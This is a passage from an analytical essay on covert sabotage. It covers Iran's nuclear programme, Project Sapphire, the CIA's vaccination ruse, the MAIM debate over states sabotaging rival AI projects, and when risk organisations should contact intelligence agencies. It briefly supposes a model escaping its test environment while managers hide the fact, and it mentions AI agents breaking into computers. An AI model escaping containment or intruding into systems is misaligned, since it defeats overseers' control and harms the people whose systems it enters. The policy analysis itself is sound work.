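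These strikes did far more harm to outsiders than any of the sabotage did. Iran's government counted more than 1,000 dead in June 2025 alone. In September 2026 Iran's president showed the United Nations a photograph of students at a school attacked during American missile strikes. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for the world's oil, and the price of oil rose above $126, according to *Will The Iranian Regime Survive?* (2026), an opinion article in Eurasia Review. *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* (Ben Ari, 2026) reported that shipping there was still disrupted in August.

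### Project Sapphire

Kazakhstan has offered to store Iran's enriched uranium as part of a peace deal, according to RFE/RL's *Project Sapphire*. The proposed site is the Ulba Metallurgical Plant, from which the United States once secretly removed a dangerous stockpile without an attack.

When the Soviet Union broke up, more than half a tonne of highly enriched uranium was left at the plant from a project to build submarines. It was about 90% enriched, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Project Sapphire* (2014) says there was enough for 24 bombs. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Project Sapphire* (1995) describes the building where it was kept as "ill-protected". The US government learned of the uranium in autumn 1993.

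Kazakhstan agreed to give up the uranium. According to the Kazakh account in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Ulba Metallurgical Plant*, President Nursultan Nazarbayev started the project himself, with Russia's full knowledge. Janet Bogue, an American diplomat posted there, recalls in ADST's *Operation Sapphire* (2020) that the main obstacle was the US government in Washington. American specialists began repacking the material in October 1994. The United States flew out 581 kg on 21 November and announced the operation two days later.

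The United States then diluted the uranium into fuel for civilian use under IAEA safeguards. This did more than delay its use in a bomb, which would now require somebody to enrich it again. The operation provoked no hostile reaction and caused no known harm. Secrecy kept thieves and buyers from learning about a poorly guarded store, and was needed only until the uranium was gone.

Project Sapphire was unusually easy because the uranium was in one place, it fitted into cargo aircraft, and its owner did not want it. Iran wants to keep its uranium, and a senior security official there has refused to let any of it leave the country. A secret removal also can't take away knowledge, such as any understanding of the six researchers' technique at the laboratory that worries them. But Sapphire is a reason to ask a government for help before assuming it will refuse.

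### The CIA's vaccination ruse

In 2011 the CIA was trying to confirm that Osama bin Laden was living in a house in Abbottabad, Pakistan. It recruited a Pakistani doctor to run a hepatitis B vaccination drive there, to try to get DNA from people in the house. By most public accounts the drive never obtained it. The Guardian revealed the ruse in July 2011, two months after American forces killed bin Laden, and reported that the vaccinators had left a poorer district without giving the follow-up doses.

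The vaccination drive was clandestine collection rather than covert action. The harm came from its cover story, which exploited parents' trust in vaccinators.

The Taliban had been telling parents for years that vaccination campaigns were a Western plot, and now they had a real example to cite. *In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2022) measured the effect by using a large household survey to compare children born before and after the news, in districts with different levels of electoral support for Islamist parties. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann expected parents in districts with strong support to be more likely to believe the Taliban.

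Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Suppose that before the news, 60% of children were vaccinated both in districts where Islamist parties are strong and in districts where they are weak. Afterwards the rate is 40% in the first group and 58% in the second. The method attributes the two-point fall in the second group to things that affected the whole country, such as a shortage of vaccine. Subtracting it from the 20-point fall in the first group gives an estimated effect of 18 points, or 30% of the original rate.

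The study found a fall of 23% to 39% in districts with strong support for Islamist parties, relative to those with weak support. SciTechDaily reports that the fall was larger among girls than boys. An earlier version of the paper expressed the result as a fall of 12% to 20% for each standard deviation (a statistical unit of spread) increase in support for those parties.

These figures reflect differences between districts and do not mean that vaccination fell by a third across Pakistan. The method would miss any loss of trust that was equal everywhere. It also assumes that the two groups of districts would otherwise have changed in the same way, which is uncertain because some militants banned vaccination in the areas they controlled and others murdered vaccinators. Nor can the study fully separate the effect of the ruse from that of the Taliban's use of it. The Cato Institute's *In Vaccines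 We Trust?* says only that the revelation lent credibility to a campaign that dated from the early 2000s.

Polio figures are even harder to interpret. Pakistan recorded 198 cases in 2011, 58 in 2012 and 306 in 2014. The ruse may have contributed to the later rise, but cases fell in the first year, so it is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

In January 2013 the deans of a dozen American schools of public health complained to President Obama. His adviser Lisa Monaco replied in May 2014 that the CIA's director had ordered the agency in August 2013 not to make operational use of vaccination programmes or their workers. She said the agency would not use genetic material obtained through such programmes either. The order was welcome, but it could hardly have reassured parents during the nine months before anyone told them about it. A later director could withdraw it, it does not cover other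 kinds of aid work, and outsiders cannot check whether the agency obeys it.

This case is particularly important for pandemic risk because vaccination is one of the main defences against pandemics. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem. In November 2026 the US State Department offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, and Iran said the offer could tempt IAEA inspectors to spy. Grossi had to write to Iran promising that his staff would try to protect confidential information.

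### What the public record leaves out

In 1976 a US Senate committee led by Frank Church reported that the CIA had carried out about 900 major or sensitive covert action projects since 1961, and several thousand smaller ones. Historians know only a few of them well, and those few are not a random sample.

Successful operations can stay hidden, because sabotage works best when the target blames bad luck and an agency that has fooled a target once will want to do it again. If Stuxnet had not spread outside Natanz, Iranian engineers might have kept blaming poor workmanship. Failures are more likely to reach the newspapers because they often leave prisoners, wreckage and angry allies.

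Successes can also become better known than failures, because governments like to publicise them. American officials announced Project Sapphire almost as soon as the uranium was safe, and far more people have heard of the commandos at Vemork than of the failed glider raid that preceded them. A failure that the target never noticed may stay secret for good, because nobody who knows about it has a reason to mention it.

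The table covers 40 hypothetical operations, half of which succeed. It shows what the public would see if 10% of successes and 60% of failures became known, and what it would see if those figures were swapped.

| | All operations | Known to the public if failures surface more often | Known to the public if successes surface more often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 20 | 2 | 12 |
| Failed | 20 | 12 | 2 |
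| Apparent success rate | 50% | 14% | 86% |

In either case the public knows about 14 operations, and cannot tell from them whether successes or failures are overrepresented. Defenders of covert action who point to secret successes may be right, and so may critics who suspect secret disasters, but neither can prove it from the published cases. Anyone who cites Stuxnet for or against proposals to sabotage AI projects has the same problem.

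The gaps make delay much harder to measure than harm to outsiders. Such harm often appears in ordinary records, such as Pakistan's household survey, which researchers can study without the CIA's help. The best evidence of delay is in the files of the attacker and the target, and sometimes it was never recorded. An agency may also take credit for stopping a programme that was already failing, as the German one was.

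A country's reaction to an attack can stay hidden for years. Outsiders learned how large Iraq's secret programme had become only because Saddam invaded Kuwait, lost the war and had to let inspectors in. If he had not invaded, many people might have gone on thinking the Osirak strike was an unqualified success until Iraq tested a bomb.

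## Should states be ready to sabotage one another's AI projects?

The attacks on Osirak and Natanz targeted countries much weaker than the attackers. A government that sabotaged an American or Chinese AI project would be attacking a nuclear-armed state that could retaliate. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) nevertheless expect states to threaten such sabotage, and think the threat could keep the peace, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a catastrophic-risk organisation, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

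The argument starts from superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that had it alone might invent new weapons fast enough to overpower everyone else, perhaps even neutralising their nuclear forces. A state that lost control of it would also endanger everyone. Either way, rivals would fear for their survival, so they would damage the project before it was finished. If every government expects this, none will dare to make an open bid for dominance.

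The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. But a nuclear power threatens to retaliate if attacked, whereas under MAIM a state attacks a rival that has so far only built something. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics by Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), compares this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. It dates from September 2025, five months before the second war with Iran began.

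### Prediction and advice

MAIM is partly a prediction about what states will do anyway. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies and military cyber units already have the job of spying on rivals' technology and preparing to disrupt it. They also think AI projects are easy targets because security at most companies is lax, the largest data centres are too big and hot to bury easily, and the supply of advanced chips depends on a few fragile links.

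The rest is advice on how to make this situation less dangerous. Governments should agree on an escalation ladder, which runs from covert sabotage through open cyber attacks and physical attacks on data centres to wider hostilities. Starting at the bottom gives the rival a chance to stop. Governments should also tell each other which kinds of AI work would provoke them. They should build data centres far from cities, let the other side inspect them, and avoid fortifying them in ways that look like preparation for a bid for dominance.

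For this to work, each side needs to be able to see and disrupt what the other is doing, and both need to share some idea of where the limits are. They also need to leave harmless projects alone, because a state that expects sabotage whatever it does has no reason to hold back.

The evidence for the prediction is thin. David Abecassis, giving only his own views in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, asks why governments were not already threatening or sabotaging each other's AI projects, apart from restricting chip exports. In the RAND proposal *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr sees little sign that Washington or Beijing thinks this way. American officials assume they can stay ahead, and most reports on Chinese experts describe a gradual contest in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Covert sabotage could be going on unnoticed.

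The prediction also assumes that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, points out that this depends on the size of the lead, since reaching superintelligence a week earlier would not guarantee supremacy. Peter Wildeford, who wrote *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and his colleague Oscar Delaney note that the two countries are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a lead of a few months could be enough if the leader starts an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems research and build their successors without human help. This is a good answer if a recursion would be as fast as they fear, but nobody has seen a complete one.

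If the prediction is wrong, a government that follows the advice might create a new danger. Even if the prediction is right, the advice is useful only if it makes sabotage safer than it would be without any rules.

### Agreeing on a line and seeing who crosses it

To deter a rival, a state has to tell it what not to do and be able to tell if it does. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest a recursion as the main red line. Abecassis thinks this is about as late as a state could react, because little would then separate ordinary automated programming from a decisive weapon. A rival could also approach the line in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. Drawing the line earlier does not help much, since developers improve many abilities at once and often can't predict how good the next model will be at any one of them. A model that is better at programming, for example, will probably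 also be better at AI research.

Mazarr doubts that such a line exists. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, and much sooner in some fields than in others.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence often works without a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyber attack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems willing to test how destructive it would have to be. They also say that most projections give a recursion months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving time to act. A vague threat can deter, but everybody would notice if the American power grid went down, whereas a company could hand the last of its research to AI systems with no visible sign outside the building.

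Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) examines whether states could detect a rival's progress towards superintelligence. It appeared in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits. Arnold argues that chips, computing power and data centres may be a poor guide to how close a country is, because new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data could matter just as much. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American officials said it had surprised them. A government that fears sabotage also has good reason to spread false information about its progress.

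Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, whether or not anybody adopts MAIM. That seems a fair reply to those who blame MAIM for the race, but it is a weaker defence of the policy itself, because a government that has promised to sabotage dangerous projects will have to act on whatever poor information it has.

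*Superintelligence Strategy* expresses the hope that inspections will eventually replace much of the spying, and argues that the threat of sabotage gives a state the leverage to demand them. Abecassis calls this circular because the state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat, but can get them only if the rival already believes the threat. He thinks the state might avoid this problem by threatening something else the rival values, which is more like blackmail and makes war more likely. The problem may be less serious than he suggests, since ordinary spying could support a first, cruder threat. But the state would then rely most on spies before the two sides had agreed to anything.

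### Damage that the target can repair

Abecassis also doubts that sabotage would stop a determined rival. Developers monitor training runs closely and can restore a saved copy if something goes wrong. An attack on the hardware would have to reach many different kinds of machine, run by different organisations, before anybody switched them off. Even Stuxnet broke only about 11% of the centrifuges at Natanz. In the role-playing exercises he has seen, American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides but never forced either to stop.

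Physical attacks have a similar problem. In an earlier essay, Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller argued that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. They also pointed out that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it destroyed, so it might as well carry on and hope the attack fails.

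Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it does not prevent superintelligence. A rival that expects sabotage has to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. If other states threaten only the riskiest methods, such as a recursion, the rival may choose a safer one. This last point is their best, because it means the rival can gain something by holding back, which the RAND argument overlooks. But it depends on outsiders being able to tell a safer project from a riskier one. The rest of the reply supports a policy of slowing rivals down, which is much less than the "mutual assured" malfunction in MAIM's name.

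### The temptation to strike first

Arnold describes how two frightened governments might reason. If the other side thinks we are close, it will attack and we will lose, so we should attack first. Each side knows that the other can reason this way too, which makes waiting seem even more dangerous.

The RAND group had a similar worry and warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr explains that peace held during the Cold War because neither side could disarm the other by striking first. Each could safely wait, since it would still be able to retaliate after an attack. MAIM reverses this by making the first strike central to the strategy.

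Hendrycks and Khoja argue that critics should not judge MAIM by the standards of nuclear deterrence. This answers one of Wildeford and Delaney's objections, that a state might not know whom to blame for an attack. If the aim is to stop a project rather than to punish somebody, the victim doesn't need to know who attacked it. But the argument does not answer Mazarr's concern about whether a government that is unsure can safely wait.

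Hendrycks and Khoja also reject the RAND group's charge that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive". They see it as self-defence against a bid for total power. They expect states to fear such a bid whatever anyone recommends, and think a weak AI power such as Russia might even prefer preventive war. An escalation ladder with small first steps could give frightened leaders an option short of a missile strike. It could also make the first step easier to take, and the target of a small covert attack may not be able to tell that the attacker meant it to stay small.

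RAND researchers have proposed making AI projects harder to attack instead. Mazarr suggests that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He also wants the United States to keep up with its rivals, invest heavily in intelligence, and protect its data centres and the wider society from AI-related harm. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise want to discourage conflict by making the AI industry more resilient.

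These plans conflict with MAIM, which needs data centres to stay visible and vulnerable. Mazarr would hide, disperse and harden some of them. That would reduce the temptation to strike, but a rival who believed in MAIM might see the construction as the start of a bid for dominance. It would also make it harder for each side to learn what the other was doing, although Mazarr wants them to be able to.

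### MIRI's case for a negotiated halt

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI's technical governance team, Barnett and Scher (2025) consider a "Threat of Sabotage" world as one of four possible futures. They are unsure how likely or stable it would be. To keep it stable, each side would have to be able to detect and disrupt a forbidden project within the "breakout time", the time a country needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level. If a country could break out in three months and its rival needed four to notice, the rival would be too late to prevent it.

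An AI company would also need to be secure enough to keep its models away from terrorists but vulnerable enough for foreign governments to spy on and sabotage it. Victims would learn from each act of sabotage how to prevent the next one, so saboteurs might eventually run out of methods. Barnett and Scher suggest that governments could lengthen breakout times by dismantling data centres or chip factories, as some countries scrapped warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. They also suggest that governments could ban data centres in bunkers or submarines.

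They rate the danger of war in this world as high and the danger of losing control of AI as medium. The second rating reflects a gap in MAIM's logic. Two countries might stop each other from seeking military dominance but still rush to build superintelligence for economic reasons, and might then lose control of it.

MIRI's team prefers what it calls an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, followed at some point by a halt that might last decades. The team judges that the risks of war and loss of control would be low if countries managed to achieve such a halt. Barnett and Scher admit that a global halt is not politically feasible at present.

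The team later drafted a treaty for such a halt, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Member states could pass on what their intelligence agencies had found, and the treaty's inspectors could investigate suspicious sites. If a country was still trying to build superintelligence, members could take "protective actions" as a last resort, including cyber sabotage and military force. MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had written in *Time* magazine in 2023 that countries in such an agreement should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre.

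MIRI and Hendrycks disagree partly about what should come before an attack. Under the treaty, governments would already have agreed on a public limit, and inspectors would usually have had a chance to correct a mistake. MAIM can begin with one government relying on its own spies and its own idea of the limit, although Hendrycks and his co-authors hope for inspections later. Abecassis would have governments set the limit much earlier, at advanced chip production or large concentrations of computing power, which are easier to monitor. This would delay some benefits of AI. Under either the treaty or MAIM, an attack on China or the United States could start a war.

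### A crisis at 60%

Suppose a government is 60% sure that a rival's data centre holds a project that will soon give the rival an overwhelming advantage. If not, the site is harmless, perhaps part of a new national cloud service, which is Arnold's example of a false alarm. The government can wait, call the rival on a hotline, or sabotage the site at once.

Let the harm from a successful dangerous project be 100. A surprise attack removes 80% of that harm, but retaliation costs 30 whether or not the site was dangerous. If the government calls first, the rival lets inspectors settle the question. The government then attacks only if the project is dangerous, but the rival has had time to prepare, so the attack removes only 70% of the harm. These numbers are invented, and the expected harm from each choice is:

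- waiting: 0.6 × 100 = 60
- sabotage at once: 0.6 × 20 + 30 = 42
- calling first: 0.6 × (30 + 30) = 36

The table changes one fact at a time. It assumes that, after a call, the government attacks only if attacking would do less harm than leaving the project alone.

| What is different | Wait | Call first | Sabotage at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 36 | 42 |
| Sabotage removes only 30% of the harm (25% after a call) | 60 | 60 | 72 |
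| Retaliation leads to a war that costs 100 | 60 | 60 | 112 |
| The project finishes before inspectors arrive | 60 | 60 | 42 |
| The rival's answer reveals nothing | 60 | 48 | 42 |

The choice depends less on the 60% figure than on whether the attack would do lasting damage, how the rival would respond, how much time is left, and whether a call would lead to evidence. In the first row, calling is better than immediate sabotage until the government is 75% sure. In the second and third rows, sabotage would be no better than waiting even if the government were certain. The table leaves out the possibility that the rival agrees to stop, which would favour calling.

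A government that feared human extinction might object that a war should score far below 30 on this scale. If retaliation scored only 1, sabotage would beat waiting as soon as the chance of danger passed 1.25%. The most worrying thing about the calculation is that, when the stakes are that high, almost any suspicion seems to justify an attack, and the rival can do the same sum about the first government's data centres. A government that acted on such weak suspicions would also attack dozens of harmless sites for each dangerous one.

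### The channel that exists so far

The United States and China have been trying to set up a hotline for AI since 2023. When their officials met in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the discussion to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). That November the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration at first showed little interest in further talks, but changed its mind in spring 2026 after the AI company Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities.

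In September 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI and a separate channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes an American statement about "Super Intelligence", the term Trump prefers, and a Chinese one about "AI". According to the Greek technology site InfoCom, the White House did not say when the channel would open, which incidents would count or what each side would have to reveal.

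Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the channel to deal mainly with accidents. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an accidental AI cyber attack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that one government might notify the other if an AI agent broke into computers in either country. Both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents.

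A quick call could be very useful in such a case, because the victim might otherwise take the accident for an act of war. A call would help much less with a suspected project, because nothing announced so far would oblige the rival to admit inspectors. In the table, a call that reveals nothing is slightly worse than immediate sabotage, because it warns the rival.

On 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still described the channel as under development. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for Washington, had said he also expected the two countries to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release. Such exchanges could help each side interpret the other's test results, if they ever agreed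 to share them.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen the following week. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Bessent said in the same interview that America's best protection against foreign AI was for its companies to keep "their substantial lead". If Hendrycks and his co-authors are right about how states behave, a growing American lead would also give China its strongest motive to sabotage those companies.

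## When and how should a catastrophic-risk organisation contact an intelligence agency?

If rival governments are ready to sabotage each other's AI projects, a tip about a suspicious data centre could lead to an attack on it. The six researchers' report on the foreign laboratory could also lead to an attack. An organisation that might one day hold such information should decide in advance when it would contact an agency, because it may have only hours to act once it has something to report.

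### Four questions to ask first

The organisation should ask these questions in order, because if the answer to either of the first two is no, it should usually take the matter elsewhere.

1. Is the danger specific and credible? An officer needs a person, a place or a date to check, and some reason to believe the report.
2. Can the agency do something that a regulator, a company or a health body cannot? It can recruit sources abroad and intercept messages, but it usually can't inspect a factory or recall a product.
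3. Would telling the agency spread the hazard? Everyone who reads a dangerous method could leak it, and officials might want it for their own side.
4. Can the organisation undo the contact? Nobody can make officials forget what they have read, so the organisation should ask what a mistake would cost, who would pay for it, and whether waiting would be worse.

Suppose a stranger emails the institute for advice on growing a pathogen and reveals where he means to release it. The institute should call the police at once. In the United States it should also call the FBI, which is both a police force and an intelligence agency. The threat is specific, and the institute can forward the emails as evidence without teaching officials a new way to cause harm. Police can also search the man's home and arrest him, which a health body can't do. A mistake could send armed officers to an innocent man's door,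 but he would at least learn of the accusation and could answer it.

In the second case, an employee of an AI company tells the institute that a model broke out of its test environment and that managers hid this. Her account may be specific, and documents or a second witness could make it credible. But the company's identity and location are already known, so a regulator or a government testing institute is better placed to ask for its records. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) points out that US intelligence agencies are not free to spy on American companies. An agency becomes useful if a foreign service has stolen the model, or if the model is still running uncontrolled on somebody else's computers. The last two questions mostly concern the employee, because the details might identify her. Whistleblower law protects some ways of reporting better than others,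 so she should see a lawyer before the institute passes anything on.

The third case is a philosopher's argument that a technology 40 years away could let a small group seize power permanently. This fails the first question because an officer would have nobody to investigate. The philosopher should publish the argument, or discuss it with civilian science advisers if part of it seems dangerous to print. A spy agency would be a poor audience for that part because it might want to develop an idea for seizing power.

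The finding about the foreign laboratory is harder than any of these. An agency can investigate abroad, so the second question favours contact. But the researchers have only "some reason to believe" that the laboratory has noticed the technique. They could report what they know about the laboratory and leave out how the two published methods fit together, at least until an officer with biological training explains why that is needed. A mistaken report could still lead to the sabotage of an innocent vaccine project, and the researchers would probably never find out. Other groups may have read the same two papers and be wondering what to do.

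### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose five groups have made the discovery, and telling an agency would be a mistake because the laboratory is harmless and weapons scientists would find the technique interesting. Each group has a 20% chance of wrongly deciding to make contact, and one contact is enough to do the damage. If the groups decide independently, the chance that all five hold back is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one makes contact is about 67%.

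This is the unilateralist's curse, which explained why Szilard's imaginary colleagues could not keep easy nukes secret. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, compare it to an auction, where the winner tends to be whoever most overrated the prize. In their model, no agent is selfish or reckless, but each one estimates an action's value with some random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. Even if the average estimate is accurate, the most optimistic agent determines whether the action is taken. When the true value is one standard deviation of the error below zero, the chance that at least one of four agents mistakenly acts is about 50%.

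Bostrom and his co-authors give the physicist Joseph Rotblat as a possible example of someone who took a secret to his own side. By their account, he realised in 1939 that uranium could produce an enormous explosion and at first resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he confided in colleagues because he feared a German bomb, and this started Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and his co-authors think it may be too soon to say whether he was wrong to speak.

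The most obvious remedy is for the groups to compare evidence before any of them acts. But they may not know about each other, and describing the finding to strangers could spread it. Even people who have shared everything they know sometimes still disagree.

A group that can't consult anyone can set itself a higher bar for acting. It should ask what it would believe if it knew that no other group favoured acting. In a simple version of the model, which measures the estimated benefit of acting in units of the typical error, a lone agent should act on any estimate above zero. Two agents should each wait for an estimate above 0.54, and four for an estimate above 1. Few organisations could put such a number on a decision to call the FBI, or say how many others are considering the same call. In practice, the advice is to be much more cautious than if no one else were in a position to call.

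Finally, a group can keep its opinion but defer to existing law, custom or a vote. American biologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to stop experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they could settle on safety rules together. The table shows what voting would do for the five groups if each has a 20% chance of misjudging the case in either direction.

| Rule | Chance of making a contact that is unwise | Chance of missing a contact that is wise |
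|---|---|---|
| Any group may go alone | 67% | 0.03% |
| A majority must agree | 6% | 6% |
| All five must agree | 0.03% | 67% |

A majority vote does well in both columns. But for the stranger who plans an attack, the institute should follow the first rule and not poll its peers, because missing a real attack is far worse than making a needless call and polling takes time.

The figures depend on the groups making their mistakes independently. If all five trust the same misleading paper, they will tend to be wrong together. If their mistakes always coincide, the chance of error is 20% under every rule, so a vote doesn't reduce it. It would be better to consult a few people who use different sources and have no stake in the institute, and to tell them as little as possible about the method.

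Deciding who gets a vote is also difficult. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that it might be fairer to include everyone an action affects, not only those able to take it. Here that would include the foreign scientists, but asking them would warn them. Deferring to national law does not help much with an international danger either, because the most optimistic country then decides.

Their own hardest case is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the papers presumably opposed leaking them, so a vote would have kept them secret. In *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a blogger adds Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler and others who did good by defying nearly everyone, and argues that people already conform too readily. One reader answered that they should "think unilaterally, act multilaterally". Another pointed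 out that the curse assumes everybody wants the common good, whereas many of those who kept the Pentagon Papers secret had taken part in what the papers revealed. The AI company's employee would likewise learn very little from a vote among colleagues who helped to hide the incident.

But these heroes mostly defied powerful institutions, whereas someone who takes a secret to an intelligence agency is informing one. Their record is therefore weak evidence about whether doing so usually ends well.

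*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) suggests that the curse matters less when later safeguards can catch a mistake. A chemist who finds a promising drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials will test it. Society has fewer such safeguards against rare disasters and new technologies, or in areas with weak regulation. By this reasoning, the institute can send in the stranger's emails without worrying about the curse, since police and courts will check them, but no later stage reliably catches the mistake of giving officials an idea for a weapon.

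### Whom to contact

An organisation should contact someone with the expertise to understand its report and the authority to act on it. The CIA, the FBI and MI5 all have online tip lines for the public. These are suitable for reporting the stranger's emails, which any officer can understand. They are unsuitable for the pathogen finding, because several people might read a description of the method before it reached a biologist. Anyone reporting that finding should first ask for a specialist and a secure way to send the details.

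In the United States, the specialist contact for biology is an FBI agent called a weapons-of-mass-destruction coordinator. Edward You, then an agent in the FBI's biological countermeasures unit, described the system in *A View from the CT Foxhole*, an interview with the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. The FBI stations at least one coordinator in each of its 56 field offices and trains them to deal with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats. Coordinators get to know universities, companies and amateur biologists in their area before anything goes wrong. Edward You wanted scientists to report odd enquiries or equipment orders even if they weren't sure what these meant.

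Edward You and his colleagues also attended iGEM, an international competition in which student teams engineer living cells. According to Motherboard, the FBI and the Departments of Defense and State were looking for chances to build trust with amateur biologists, who mostly work in shared community laboratories. He compared the arrangement to a neighbourhood watch, in which members would notice an intruder or a suspicious newcomer before any agent could.

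It is hard to say how much danger this averted. When asked whether the amateur laboratories had produced any leads, You said there had been "no identified threats". He claimed the benefit was early warning of where the technology was going, and said scientists had flagged gene editing as a concern more than two years before. The lack of identified threats might mean that the watch deterred them, or that there was little to find. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014) supports the second explanation. It reports that amateurs struggled with even basic experiments and that trained biologists usually did the more sophisticated work.

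You also said that the amateurs developed a code of ethics through the FBI's engagement with them. *Governing nonconventional genetic experimentation* gives more credit to the amateurs. They founded the DIYbio.org network in 2009, partly to think about safety, and a congress of North American groups adopted the code in 2011. Both accounts could be partly right. iGEM likewise has its own safety and security committee, and according to *Building biosecurity for synthetic biology*, a commercial partner also screens the teams' plans for hazards. A student worried about a teammate's project can therefore go to the committee first, and involve the FBI only if somebody seems to intend harm.

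Outside the United States, an organisation may have no equivalent contact. Edward You of the FBI knew of no similar post in other countries' police forces. *Make your own laboratory* (2025) reports that German amateurs said they had little or no contact even with ordinary regulators, though several wanted more. Some European amateurs doubted that a security agency was the right partner, because accidents were the more likely problem in their laboratories.

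For AI, the nearest equivalent is a government testing body such as Britain's AI Security Institute, whose staff can assess a report about a model without needing the basics explained. It may share information with an intelligence agency, so the organisation should ask about that before reporting anything. The report from the AI company's employee could be especially valuable there. Harris and Harris say they heard repeatedly that some AI companies carefully filter what they tell the government, and one former researcher told them that companies were cracking down on staff suspected of talking to officials. They recommend direct channels between officials and technical staff.

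Another route is through cleared advisers, who are outside experts with security clearances, as MEDEA's scientists were. An adviser may be able to tell a worried colleague which office deals with a subject, though not what that office already knows. Legislators' staff are easier to reach, and can get an agency to answer a question that it would ignore from a charity. But many lack the clearance to hear a full answer, and a legislator may publicise the matter for political advantage.

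Even well-connected people can take a long time to find the right office. TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI* describes how the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run a small American firm called Gladstone AI, began briefing US officials on AI risks in 2021. Many officials agreed that the risks were significant but said another department was responsible for them. Late that year the brothers found a State Department bureau that dealt with weapons of mass destruction and emerging technologies. In October 2022 the bureau invited bids for a report on AI, and Gladstone won the contract.

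### What happens after contact

Information mostly flows from the institute to the agency. The agency may ask for more, but it will rarely say whether the tip was right or what it did, partly because an answer could expose other sources. The institute therefore can't learn from its mistakes. If it reports three laboratories over ten years and hears nothing, it won't know whether it has prevented disasters or harassed innocent scientists.

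A clearance solves part of this problem and creates others. Governments usually clear only their own citizens, and investigators ask about foreign relatives and friends. A researcher who gets a clearance may find out what became of the warning but can't tell her colleagues. If she learns about the most sensitive programmes, the US government will require her to submit related writing for review before publication, even after she stops doing that work. She may also have to stay silent when a newspaper gets the story wrong. This could be a serious drawback for a research institute whose influence depends on publishing and correcting other people's errors.

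Contact with an intelligence agency may harm staff from other countries most. Harris and Harris write that a large fraction of researchers at leading American AI companies are Chinese nationals, and that the Chinese government uses family and financial ties to recruit sources, including US citizens. Such espionage happens, but most people with relatives in China are not spies. If the institute works closely with officials who share the Harrises' suspicions, it may have to exclude some colleagues from meetings and may stop hiring people with similar backgrounds. The army was similarly wrong to distrust Szilard and Fermi. A Chinese researcher could also be in danger on a visit home if the institute's contact with the CIA became public, even if she had not known about it.

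Loss of trust can harm more than the institute itself. Foreign laboratories might stop answering its safety questions, which would leave everybody worse informed. *Trust, but Verify* (2025), on the oversight of risky biology, recommends two-way engagement, with voluntary visits to laboratories and officials who listen to practical problems. The FBI's coordinators could offer something like this because they gave their names and said what they wanted. An organisation that gathers information for an agency while claiming only to do research would also put honest researchers under suspicion, as the CIA's vaccination ruse did to real vaccinators.

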